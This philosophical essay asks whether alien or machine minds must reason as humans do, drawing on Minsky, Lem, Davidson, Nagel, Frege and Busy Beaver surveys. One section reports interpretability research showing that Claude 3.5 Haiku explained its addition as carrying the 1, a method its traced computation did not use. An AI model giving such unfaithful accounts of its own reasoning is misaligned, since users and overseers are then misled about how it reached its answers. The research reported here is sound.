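# Whether non-human intelligence must resemble human reasoning

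## What it would mean for another mind to resemble ours

Philosophers of mind ask whether a non-human intelligence must resemble human reasoning, as do astrobiologists, novelists and AI researchers. Any mind able to solve a wide range of hard problems, whether it evolved on another planet or was built in a computer laboratory, might have to think roughly as people do, or it might be just as capable while thinking quite differently.

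The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that humans and aliens could converse, provided the aliens wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. Though he admitted that his arguments were weak, he reasoned mainly that every problem-solver faces limits on space, time and materials, and that evolving minds will tend to find the same ideas for coping with them.

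The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined the opposite case in *Solaris* (1961). Scientists in the novel spend over a hundred years studying an ocean that covers a planet. The ocean is plainly active and produces strange structures that the scientists can describe mathematically but cannot understand. In a 2002 note on Lem.pl, Lem wrote that he had wanted to show people meeting something that exists but "cannot be reduced to human concepts, ideas or images". A literary study, *Revisiting Solaris* (2021), goes further, arguing that people cannot even form an adequate idea of what they fail to know.

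Minsky and Lem may disagree less directly than it seems. Minsky had in mind species that build spaceships, while Lem said that one should not call his ocean either thinking or non-thinking. How far they disagree therefore depends largely on what counts as intelligence.

### How a definition can settle the matter early

Fifty-two experts once signed a definition of intelligence as, roughly, the ability to reason, plan and think abstractly. If the word means that, then every intelligent alien can reason by definition.

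In a looser usage, intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems, including new ones, whatever the system is made of. General intelligence is intelligence that works across many kinds of problem, including kinds the system has never encountered. Reasoning is narrower. It means reaching conclusions or plans by steps in which some thoughts support others. These definitions leave open whether everything with general intelligence reasons and, if it does, whether it reasons as people do.

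Minsky uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, such as those a species must solve to build spaceships. He imagines a critic who demands a more precise definition, and he refuses because it isn't his business to tell people how to use a word. He still has to exclude some animal abilities, since coral animals build on a larger scale than the pyramids, and birds fly. He points out that evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people needed only hundreds of person-years, and that a beaver could never learn to build a dam without the machinery its genes provide. He therefore looks for fast solutions to new problems. He also remarks that if we can't say how a thing's intelligence is similar to ours, we shouldn't use the same word for it. This makes some resemblance to us part of the definition, but the requirement is fairly harmless because it concerns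 which problems a creature can solve and leaves open how it solves them.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to remove even that much. They reduced psychologists' definitions of intelligence to an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned this into a mathematical measure. For them, an environment is anything that takes in a system's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a chess game or a maze. The measure covers every environment that a computer program could describe. For each one, it uses the total reward the system would collect on average, with the total capped at 1. Simpler environments get more weight, and each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight. The system's intelligence is the weighted sum of these rewards.

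Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because chess is one environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher. Nobody can work out the scores exactly, because no program can compute the length of the shortest program in every case, and Legg and Hutter concede that they don't know how well a human would do.

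Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence places no limits on what goes on inside a system, so even a supremely intelligent system need not reason at all. They say outright that intelligence could come from capacities that humans lack. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that carries on a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic stored table. Legg and Hutter would call such a table intelligent if it did well across enough environments, however inefficient it was, though many people find that conclusion absurd.

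The measure may still reflect human judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects the extra weight for simple ones, which Legg and Hutter base on Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Part of their case for the rule comes from intelligence tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a bright person says 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. But human examiners decided that 10 is the right answer, which makes the example odd support for a universal standard. Legg and Hutter also have mathematical reasons for the rule, so this objection doesn't defeat their case, but a different choice of weights could rank the same minds in a different order.

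Some researchers think any such ranking is a mistake. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two camps, with plenty of positions in between. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists hold that there are many intelligences, each tied to a body and a setting, with no common scale. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This works very well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles. A realist would say that ants and people both solve the problem of finding a good path, using different mechanisms. A pluralist would reply that human observers impose the description "finding a good path" on the ant.

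Under the most extreme form of pluralism, non-human intelligence need not resemble human reasoning, simply because any strategy that suits its setting counts as intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that this definition would count nearly every surviving species as intelligent, making the term uninformative. Still, the pluralists are right to warn against imposing our own categories on other creatures. Their warning suggests that we should ask in what respect two minds are alike before asking whether they are alike.

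### Two ways to add 36 and 59

A large language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units loosely modelled on nerve cells and joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers first train it to predict the next word of a text, mostly text that people wrote. An algorithm repeatedly measures how far the network's predictions are from the right ones and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Engineers then train the model further to answer questions as an assistant. Nobody writes its problem-solving strategies into it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model learns these strategies during training and that its developers don't understand most of them.

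A pupil adding 36 and 59 on paper first adds 6 and 9 to get 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. She then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so her answer is 95.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how it does this. One path through the network estimates that the answer is near 92. At the same time, another path works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95. Like a schoolchild, the model has memorised the sums of single digits, but the researchers found no sign that it carries a 1. Yet when they asked how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition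 by imitating human descriptions, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

The evidence for this picture has limits. The researchers trace the steps in a more legible stand-in for the network, and they say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they also tested the last-digit path by interfering with the original model, and the result is good evidence that the path is real. The same component is active when the model fills in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it has to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers swapped in the component for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

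With the two adders side by side, we can separate five ways in which minds might resemble each other.

Two minds are alike in logic if they accept the same rules about what follows from what. A mind that shares the pupil's logic will agree that if the sum is 95, it isn't also 94. Two minds are alike in concepts if they divide up the world in the same way. The pupil thinks in ones, tens and a carried 1. Haiku forms internal states that stand for "near 92" and "ends in 5" and uses them in later steps (researchers call such states representations). Their concepts partly overlap, since both include the last digit.

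Method is the route from problem to answer, and the pupil's clearly differs from Haiku's. They differ in aims as well. The pupil may want to finish her homework or check her change, while Haiku produces 95 because its training favoured correct continuations of text. Whether Haiku wants anything is a separate question. They may also differ in experience. There is something it is like to be the pupil doing the sum, which she may find tedious, but a correct answer doesn't show whether there is anything it is like to be Haiku. Legg and Hutter leave consciousness out of their measure on similar grounds, since for their purposes it matters only if it affects performance.

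Any of these can hold without the others. Two sisters may share a logic, concepts and an aim but still add differently. To add 36 and 59, for example, one of them works out 36 plus 60 and takes away 1. People therefore have no single method for another mind to match. Machines vary too. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that many language models have separate groups of neurons that produce the digits in different positions of the answer. According to *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), researchers still disagree about whether such models follow a proper algorithm or rely on rules of thumb.

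A single model can resemble us more on one task than on another. When Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found an intermediate step that represents Texas. When they replaced it with California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This looks a lot like reasoning in the ordinary sense, although the model also uses a shortcut at the same time.

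Pluralists ask whether a language model that outputs 95 is doing arithmetic, or whether we only call it that because its outputs match ours. Once we have said that the model reaches the same answer as a person, using overlapping concepts but a different method, it isn't obvious what is left to argue about.

Haiku learned from human writing, so its similarities to us may be inherited and may be weak evidence about alien minds that had no contact with humans. The difference in how it adds is more informative, because human writing is full of explanations of how to carry the 1, and the model learned to repeat them without learning to add that way.

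### What "must" could mean

People who argue about alien minds often switch between stronger and weaker senses of "must" without noticing. The strongest sense is logical necessity. Any system that adds 36 and 59 correctly must get 95, because any other answer would be wrong. But it doesn't have to carry the one, since the language model Haiku adds correctly without carrying.

In a weaker sense of "must", an intelligence must work in certain ways because its resources are limited. A system could add by storing the answer to every sum it might meet. That takes only 10,000 entries for numbers below 100, but a hundred billion billion for numbers of up to ten digits, which is more than any brain can hold. So a finite adder that handles large numbers has to break them into parts somehow, though there may be many feasible ways to do it. Block's table machine is logically possible but hopeless in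 practice because its table would also be too large.

An even weaker claim is that evolution or training favours some way of thinking. Haiku's last-digit path makes sense for a network trained on text that uses base ten. If people wrote numbers in base twelve, the same training would presumably have produced something else. Minsky mostly makes this weaker kind of claim. He grants that the details of evolution are full of accidents and claims only that it tends to try simple ideas first. He admired one problem-solving principle but admitted that he saw no way to prove that every intelligent problem-solver must use it.

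Last, people sometimes say "must" when they mean "probably". Someone who knows only how the pupil and Haiku add might bet that the next mind that can add will also have memorised the single-digit sums. That bet is reasonable, but it rests on only two cases, and they aren't independent because Haiku learned from humans.

Different versions of the claim that other minds must resemble ours take different evidence to refute. A single coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute a claim of logical necessity. A counterexample to a claim about resources must also work within the available resources. A single exception is only weak evidence against a claim about what evolution favours, so we'd need to know how often exceptions occur.

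### Fermi's paradox

How strong a "must" we need matters in practice in the debate over why we see no aliens. Fermi's paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the Galaxy holds many old civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. In *Fermi's Paradox*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009) starts from two premises, that there are no extraterrestrials in the Solar System and that they have had more than enough time to get here. Estimates of how long one civilisation would need to colonise the Galaxy range from 1 million to 100 million years.

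Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver and colleagues estimated that Earth-like planets are about 6.4 billion years old on average, and that the earliest formed more than 9 billion years ago. The average Earth-like planet is therefore nearly 2 billion years older than Earth, a gap about nineteen times as long as the slowest of those colonisation estimates. In *Permanence*, an essay on a science fiction novel by Karl Schroeder, Ćirković notes that a billion years ago Earth had only very simple organisms, such as bacteria, and suggests that we might compare to an average civilisation roughly as those organisms compare to us.

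A planet may be much older than any civilisation on it. If intelligence hardly ever evolves, we can explain why we have not heard from other civilisations without making any claim about what minds are like. But three well-known explanations do depend on such claims. In these, advanced civilisations stop communicating, withdraw into simulated worlds, or lose their intelligence.

One old civilisation going quiet wouldn't explain why we see none, because the others would still be visible. Ćirković applies this reasoning to solutions in general, and marks down those that need many separate civilisations to meet the same end independently. An answer based on how minds develop therefore has to hold for nearly every civilisation in the Galaxy, however different their origins. Such an answer implies that alien minds are alike in at least one important respect, even if they all differ from us in that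 respect.

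## Could a mind follow a different logic or think in untranslatable concepts?

If logic alone forces other minds to resemble ours, then nobody can coherently describe a mind that thinks in some other way. Immanuel Kant offered a candidate description in sections 76 and 77 of his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He began with human understanding, which uses general concepts that leave most things about a particular case open. The concept "dog" fits a beagle and a Great Dane equally well, so someone who knows only that there is a dog next door has to look to find out which it is. For Kant, human knowledge always needs both concepts and input from the senses.

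He then imagined an understanding he called intuitive because it grasps particular things directly, without bringing them under general concepts. It would start from a whole and see from that how every part must be. We usually start from the parts. To understand a clock, we learn what each wheel does and work out how the wheels together move the hands. An intuitive understanding would also not need to distinguish the possible from the actual. We need to because we can form the concept of a golden mountain without knowing whether one exists.

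The idea of a mind that sees the whole at once is an early model of intelligence without reasoning. Such a mind would not need to infer anything, but it would not break the laws of logic.

Kant claimed only that the idea of an intuitive understanding contains no contradiction, not that such a mind exists, and he described it almost entirely by contrast with ours. The obvious candidate is God. An alien animal or a computer, like us, learns about the world only when something acts on its senses or inputs, so it falls on our side of Kant's contrast. His example shows at most that intelligence doesn't logically require reasoning. It gives us no reason to expect an intuitive understanding on another planet.

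### Frege's logical aliens

A stranger possibility is a mind that draws inferences by laws that conflict with ours. Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, traces this idea from Descartes, who held that God could have made contradictions true. Descartes admitted that we can't understand how. He compared the thought to a mountain, which we can touch but can't put our arms around.

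The German logician Gottlob Frege introduced logical aliens in *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893) to attack the theory that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work. If so, we might one day meet beings whose minds work by other laws, such as beings who deny that every object is identical with itself. A defender of the theory would report that humans find this law impossible to deny and that the aliens don't. Frege wanted to know who is right, which isn't a question about psychology because something can be true even if everybody believes it is false.

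The defender could refuse to answer and only report what each group accepts. Conant reconstructs Frege's dilemma for this response. If the aliens' judgments conflict with ours, they can't both be true, and that is already a principle of logic that covers the aliens as well as us. If the judgments are merely different, the aliens no more disagree with us than one mooing cow disagrees with another, and we have no reason to say that they deny anything.

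Ludwig Wittgenstein tried to describe such people in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. He imagines people who pile timber to any height and price it in proportion to the area the pile covers. Forty logs stacked in four layers would cost a quarter as much as the same logs in one layer. When questioned, these people say that of course you pay more if you buy more wood. Wittgenstein suggests taking a pile they call small and spreading it out in front of them. This might convince them, but they might also say that now it is a lot of wood and costs more, and that would be the end of the matter.

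Wittgenstein says we would presumably conclude that the wood sellers don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood". On that reading, their logic is fine and only their system of payment is odd. We could instead insist that they mean the same as us and reason by different rules, but this gets harder to believe as we fill in the story. The philosopher Barry Stroud asked whether they would also think a plank grows when someone turns it from its narrow edge onto its wide side. If so, it is hard to see how they ever build anything. If not, they have the ordinary idea of quantity and just don't price by it.

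Conant is drawn to a radical view he finds in Wittgenstein, that when we try to describe a logical alien, we fail to describe anything, even something impossible. The sentence "logical aliens are impossible" therefore has no clear sense either. Spinelli argues in *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, a review of a book of essays on Conant's paper, that this goes too far, and draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl's distinction between nonsense and absurdity. "But or home" is nonsense and expresses no thought. "Round square" is absurd, but we understand it well enough to see that there can't be one. Mathematicians regularly rely on this kind of understanding. For example, a common proof that there is no largest prime number starts by supposing that there is one, and readers easily follow the supposition.

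Spinelli seems right about this, but it matters little here. Nobody has described a logical alien coherently, whether because such aliens are impossible or because the phrase is meaningless.

### How much logic does a mind need?

People already disagree about logic. Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, according to which either a statement or its negation is true. Intuitionists, a school of mathematicians and logicians, don't assume this in general. To show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, a classical mathematician might consider √2 to the power √2. If that is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 squared, or 2, which is rational, so this is an example instead. An intuitionist rejects the proof because it doesn't establish which of the two cases holds. Yet Spinelli points out that neither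 side seriously believes the other isn't thinking logically.

Some philosophers even deny the law of non-contradiction, which says that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Graham Priest, for example, holds that the sentence "this sentence is false" is both true and false. In classical logic, every statement follows from a single contradiction. Suppose it is raining and also isn't raining. Since it is raining, either it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese. Since it also isn't raining, the Moon is made of cheese. Priest uses a logic that blocks the last step, so he can accept some contradictions without having to accept every statement.

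An alien that used Priest's logic, which allows some contradictions to be true, would reason in a way that at least one human already does. A mind that accepted every contradiction is harder to describe. Aristotle asked why a person who claims to think that way avoids walking into a well. If a creature believes that there is a well ahead and believes just as firmly that there isn't, neither belief can affect where it steps.

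So it seems that any mind whose thoughts can agree or conflict must have some minimum of logic, though logicians argue about exactly what that minimum is. But this is a weak constraint. Kant and Frege both took the laws of logic to prescribe how we ought to think, and people break them daily and still have thoughts. A mind can also follow a rule without having the rule as one of its thoughts. Frege wrote out the rules of inference for his notation in ordinary prose because he thought the notation couldn't express the rules it depends on. And two minds can accept the same logic but use different methods, as the pupil and Claude 3.5 Haiku do when they add 36 and 59.

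### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

Perhaps a mind could share our minimal logic but sort the world into kinds that match none of ours. Philosophers call a way of sorting things a conceptual scheme. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can't make sense of a scheme completely different from our own.

1. A mind with a completely different scheme would speak a language that we couldn't translate into ours.
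2. We can't credit a speaker with detailed beliefs unless we can interpret what it says.
3. We can't begin to interpret a speaker unless we assume that most of its beliefs are true, as far as we can judge, and fit together.
4. So if we could interpret the speaker, it would turn out to agree with us about most things. If we couldn't, we would have no grounds for saying that it had a language or a mind at all.

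Linking conceptual schemes to languages leaves out any mind without a language. A solitary ocean like the one in *Solaris* might have concepts but nobody to talk to. Davidson ties thought closely to speech, and in later work he denied that dogs have beliefs. Most people who have watched a dog chase a cat and wait under the wrong tree will find that hard to accept, because the dog seems to believe the cat is up there. If dogs can tell cats from trees without talking, we can't assume that every scheme comes with a language to test.

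We plausibly do need to interpret a creature before we can assign it detailed beliefs. It would be odd to say that a creature believes that perseverance keeps honour bright (Davidson's example) if we understood nothing it said. But we can have evidence of communication, and of some sort of mind, well before we can translate anything. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) mentions sperm whales, whose calls vary in rhythm, tempo and ornament with context, although biologists still don't know what much of this variation does. A radio signal from space could also be clearly artificial even if we couldn't read it.

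Davidson could reply that a language we haven't translated differs from one we never could translate. He discusses a chain of cases meant to lead us to a language we could never translate. In his example, we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too far from English for us to translate. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. A Saturnian might tell us so, but then we should wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

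This question may have an answer. Suppose that Saturnians, after listening to Plutonians, keep warning us about comets that nobody else has seen, and the comets arrive. We would soon believe that Plutonians know about comets. The warnings are the part of Plutonian that has reached us in English, so Davidson can reply that we only get evidence about the parts we can translate. Still, if those parts turned out to be language, it would be strange to insist that the rest was not language.

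Philosophers call the assumption that a speaker is mostly right the principle of charity. Davidson illustrates it with a friend who watches a ketch sail by and calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend might have misjudged the mast's position, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently than we do. We reinterpret his word rather than attribute a silly belief to him. With a complete stranger, we have to interpret all his words this way, because we know neither what they mean nor what he believes, and we can only work out one by making assumptions about the other.

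Davidson's account of how a translator gets started is convincing, and it leaves room for mistakes that we can explain. But it describes a condition for successful translation, and nothing guarantees that translation will succeed. A creature that senses magnetic fields and lives for ten thousand years may have few beliefs about rocks and rain for us to agree with. The translator would then fail to get started, even though the creature would still have thoughts.

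Davidson also argues that we can't make sense of an alien scheme as a set of beliefs that are largely true but untranslatable, because we don't understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to give, for every sentence, a result such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German. But Tarski was setting a test for theories that we state in our own language. It follows that we can't state what would make an untranslatable sentence true, but not obviously that no such sentence could be true.

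Davidson says that if we can't make sense of conceptual schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either. He therefore did not conclude that all minds share one scheme, and anyone who cites him to show that aliens must think like us is claiming more than he did.

### What we may be unable to conceive

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that arguments like Davidson's limit the universe to what our minds can grasp, when it may contain things that creatures like us could never conceive. To make this plausible, he considered people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand some truths that the rest of us can, such as those of relativity theory. If these people were the most advanced creatures in existence, one of them could still speculate that the world contained things none of them could ever grasp, and the speculation would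 be meaningful and correct. Similarly, there may be truths that we can never understand but that some other possible mind could.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds Nagel's example less decisive than it looks. The example explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our reach, but Davidson knew he was departing from the natural view. His reason was the argument from Tarski about truth and translation, which Nagel never discusses. The complaint is fair, though it defends Davidson only if the argument from Tarski works.

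Edward then describes a case that Davidson could accept. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and show how on the board. The child knows every piece and every move that comes up but can't follow the explanation, and never will. So a truth can be fully expressible in our language and still be beyond our understanding.

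A mind could therefore surpass ours in two ways. It might have concepts that we can't acquire, though Davidson disputes this. It might also combine concepts we already have in ways we can't follow, a possibility to which his argument doesn't apply. Mathematicians have been able to check and analyse results found by AI, including a 2026 disproof of a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, but there is no guarantee that this will continue.

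### Concepts that only a machine might use

Davidson's translator starts from the sentences a speaker accepts as true, but researchers studying a neural network can also examine its internal workings. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a language model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, which they call xeno-representations. Because the model already works in English, this would be a gap in an otherwise successful translation, and Davidson thought we could understand gaps of that kind.

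Their main proposal is to separate locating a representation from interpreting it. To locate one, researchers look for a pattern of activity that recurs across many inputs, then strengthen or remove it and check whether the model's behaviour changes consistently. They also make comparable random changes, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and repeat the test on fresh data. They don't need to know what the pattern stands for at any stage. When Anthropic's researchers swapped Haiku's internal representation of Texas for that of California, they had both located a state and interpreted it. A xeno-representation would be a state that people could locate and manipulate but never adequately interpret.

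Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. In one, the same internal state in a model responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how to read a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. People would say that each overturns an expectation. The model might be grouping them by something more exact, for which "overturned expectation" is only a rough translation.

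They also argue mathematically that many such things could exist. They treat the possible internal states of a network as an infinite set. Each property of those states corresponds to the subset of states that have it. A description is a finite string of symbols, so we could put all possible descriptions in a numbered list, starting with the shortest. Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include every subset of an infinite set. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, so some properties have no description.

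Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. If there are N states, there are 2^N properties, and we could in principle describe any of them by marking each state as having the property or not. This is impractical even for a small network. A network of 100 units, each either on or off, has 2^100 states, or about 10^30, and nearly all of its properties have no description much shorter than the full list of 10^30 marks.

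But this argument works equally well for 100 coins on a table. They also have 2^100 arrangements and a vast number of properties that nobody could ever describe, yet we don't think the coins have alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept this objection, since most of these properties are arbitrary ways of dividing up the set of states. They treat whether trained models use any distinctions outside human concepts as an empirical question.

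Anything that a network computes has a manageable description, because we can write down the network's connections and specify which part to read. Even if every unit in the toy network connects to every other, this takes about 10,000 numbers, not 10^30. So if a model has concepts that we can't understand, they won't be among the properties that are too complex to describe. We could write down any distinction the model uses in full and still be like the child at the chessboard, with a complete explanation that we couldn't follow.

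It would also be hard to show that such a state represents anything. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about brains. Suppose a state occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and never be mistaken, and correlations can't settle which. Similarly, if we found a state in a language model but couldn't interpret it, it might represent a distinction foreign to us, or, like a cog in a clock, it might help produce the output without representing anything.

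Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system uses a state for, and how the state contributes to success or failure at a task. If that approach works, we could have good reason to say that a state carries information before we know what the information is about. This would weaken the claim that interpretation has to come first, at least for simple representations, though a state needs to do much more than track something to count as a belief.

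Nobody has yet confirmed a xeno-representation. Researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside language models, such as places, sentiment and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues reply that many of the methods need examples labelled by people, so they tend to find concepts people already have words for. That explanation is reasonable, but a model trained mostly on human writing should contain a lot of human concepts anyway. The absence of strange ones is therefore weak evidence about how a mind with a different history would classify things.

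Davidson's argument is strongest as an account of when we would be entitled to call something a mind. It limits which minds can exist only if people could recognise any mind there is, and he gives no reason to believe that. Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds couldn't recognise a proof in relativity theory as a proof, but it would still be one. The scientists in *Solaris* may be in a similar position. Their failure to understand the ocean doesn't show that it doesn't think, even though they can't justify saying that it does.

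## Minsky's argument that shared limits lead to shared ideas

Logic alone places few constraints on how other minds work, so anyone who expects aliens to think like us needs another premise. Minsky's was that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He argued that an animal that copes well with these limits must have some way to represent its situation and some way to work on that representation.

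Minsky's economics argument is that a mind working under limits does better if it has symbols for objects, causes and goals, and remembers the procedures it works out. His sparseness argument is that evolving minds will keep coming across the same few ideas, such as arithmetic, because nothing else as simple serves the same purpose. He concludes that aliens will share these ideas with us, and that we can use them to start a conversation.

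Minsky needs both arguments because the economics argument could hold and we still couldn't talk to aliens. They might predict events using a method that we would never recognise as an idea of cause.

### Objects, causes and goals

Minsky's case for objects starts from the number of possible scenes. If a scene has 50 features that may each be present or absent, there are 2^50 combinations, or about a quadrillion. An animal that remembered only whole scenes would practically never meet the same one twice, so it could never use what it had learned. If it groups some of the features as a wolf, it can recognise the wolf in another valley and in worse light, and remember what wolves do.

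For Minsky, a cause is a feature that helps to predict which actions lead to which results. When many small influences combine, the number of combinations again grows exponentially, so a mind has to find parts of the situation that it can change without disturbing everything else. Goals help it decide how to spend its time. Minsky's model for this was the General Problem Solver, a theory that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. In it, a system reaches a goal by replacing a hard problem with easier ones. For example, a traveller who wants to get from Leeds to Lima can't walk there, so she looks for a flight, which leaves her the easier problem of getting to the airport.

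Minsky sees a trace of this machinery in grammar. In "It soon will start to rain", English speakers supply a subject although nobody is doing the raining. But Spanish speakers say *llueve*, with no subject, so the example may show more about English than about minds. His better point is that we can use a whole thought, such as "the wolf is in the cave", as part of another, such as "she doesn't know that the wolf is in the cave". This lets a mind think about its own thoughts with the same machinery it uses to think about wolves. Minsky holds that aliens that can't do this won't have general intelligence, however good their other skills are.

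Minsky imagines a critic who asks why aliens couldn't perceive whole scenes at once, without dividing them into things. He replies that every animal's brain needs food and makes the animal clumsier, and that dividing a scene into parts lets the animal apply its whole brain to each part. He compares a holistic memory to a hologram. Holograms make it easy to check whether one picture contains a copy of another, but hard to check whether a picture contains two shapes with a particular relation between them, because the shapes can't be accessed separately. Two holograms also match only if the entire scenes are nearly identical.

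This argument is a good reply to the view that a mind could do without dividing the world into parts, but it doesn't show that those parts must be the objects humans recognize. A creature that lives in open water might get by with currents and gradients, and have little use for the idea of separate solid things.

### The survey of small machines

Minsky's sparseness argument began with an experiment on Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that moves along a tape of squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each internal state and each symbol the machine might read, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Turing machines can carry out any procedure that a computer can, so a list of all possible tables is a list of all possible programs.

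Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow explored the list from the beginning. Some of the first few thousand machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. All the rest repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky took this to be the seed of arithmetic. He expected that any different way of counting would need a much more complicated machine, so a growing mind would first find many machines that counted in the ordinary way.

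Brady's *The Busy Beaver Game and the Meaning of Life* mentions a 1962 footnote in which Minsky announced a result, reached with Bobrow, about machines with two states and two symbols. There are 8^4 = 4,096 tables of that size, which fits "the first few thousand", so this was probably the same survey. Brady looked at machines with three states. He estimates that about 95% of small machines behave trivially when started on a blank tape, much as Minsky found. But he gives two different examples of the more interesting ones. One counts in binary, and the other, a type he calls an Xmas Tree, sweeps back and forth along a stretch of tape that grows at both ends.

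With five states the variety is much greater. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) worked out whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines ever stops. Their methods settled all but 13 automatically, and each of the 13 needed its own proof. One runs chaotically for more than 10^51 steps before falling into a loop. Another keeps two counts in a notation based on the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which 12 is 10101 because it is 8 + 3 + 1. A third uses a disguised Gray code, a way of counting that changes only one digit at a time, as in 00, 01, 11, 10.

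As Minsky predicted, counting keeps turning up in machines that nobody designed. But slightly bigger machines count in different ways, and some do other things entirely. An alien that discovered arithmetic early might share our numbers but use them quite differently.

The order of the list also depends on starting with Turing's kind of rules. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, though a well-known theorem limits the difference. If a program of c bits can translate one language into another, the shortest program for any result is at most c bits longer in the new language. Those extra bits hardly matter for very complex results, but sparseness is about the simplest ones, and a translator thousands of bits long could completely reorder a list of short programs. Minsky raises a related concern when he warns against relying on introspection. Standing on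 two feet feels simple to us only because complex machinery in the brain handles it, and some aliens might find it astonishing.

Arithmetic would probably come early on most lists anyway, because any machine that repeats an action and leaves a mark each time is already keeping a tally. We can't assume that other ideas would also come early.

### Why arithmetic has no close rivals

Minsky explains the survey by saying that there are too few small sets of rules for every complex outcome to have one. To make this exact, we can count programs as strings of zeros and ones. There are 2^21 − 1 programs of at most 20 bits, or about two million. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, and each program produces at most one of them. So at most one string in about 2^79, or 600 billion trillion, has a program that short. Because very few complex outcomes have a simple rule behind them, two minds that both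 try simple rules first have a fair chance of finding the same outcomes.

Minsky also claims that simple ideas are isolated from each other, but this doesn't follow. A string of 100 alternating zeros and ones has a very short program. To produce the same string with the 37th digit flipped, the program needs only one extra instruction, and seven bits are enough to specify the position. Similarly, "add as usual, except that 2 + 2 = 5" is a short rule, but it doesn't fit the rest of arithmetic. Someone who adds one pebble to three gets 4, but if she rearranges the same pebbles into two pairs and adds those, she gets 5. Arithmetic has no close rivals because its parts depend on each other, so a change in one place forces changes everywhere.

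In one of Minsky's examples, we drop the number 4 and let 2 + 2 equal 5. Then 5 has to be even, as do 7 and 9, and by the time we have made arithmetic consistent again, 5 behaves exactly as 4 used to, so we have only renamed the numbers.

Or suppose we make 139 equal 145. Subtracting 139 from both sides gives 0 = 6, so 7 becomes 1, 8 becomes 2, and 4 + 5 = 3. This is called counting modulo 6, and it works like a clock with six hours. Minsky calls such systems useless for keeping track of real things. This is a little harsh, since we keep track of the days of the week modulo 7, but a shepherd counting modulo 6 couldn't tell six sheep from none.

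The step to 0 = 6 requires subtraction. A creature that could only add and multiply might accept that 139 equals 145 and still count correctly up to 144 before going back to 139. It would never make a mistake with a small flock. Minsky argues that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary". This creature's system is arbitrary, because its rule contains two numbers that ordinary counting doesn't need, but it isn't unthinkably complicated.

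Minsky's other example is from his school days, when he heard that minus times minus is plus and spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of two. He gave up, and his essay wrongly asserts that no three-signed arithmetic exists, but this mistake helps his argument.

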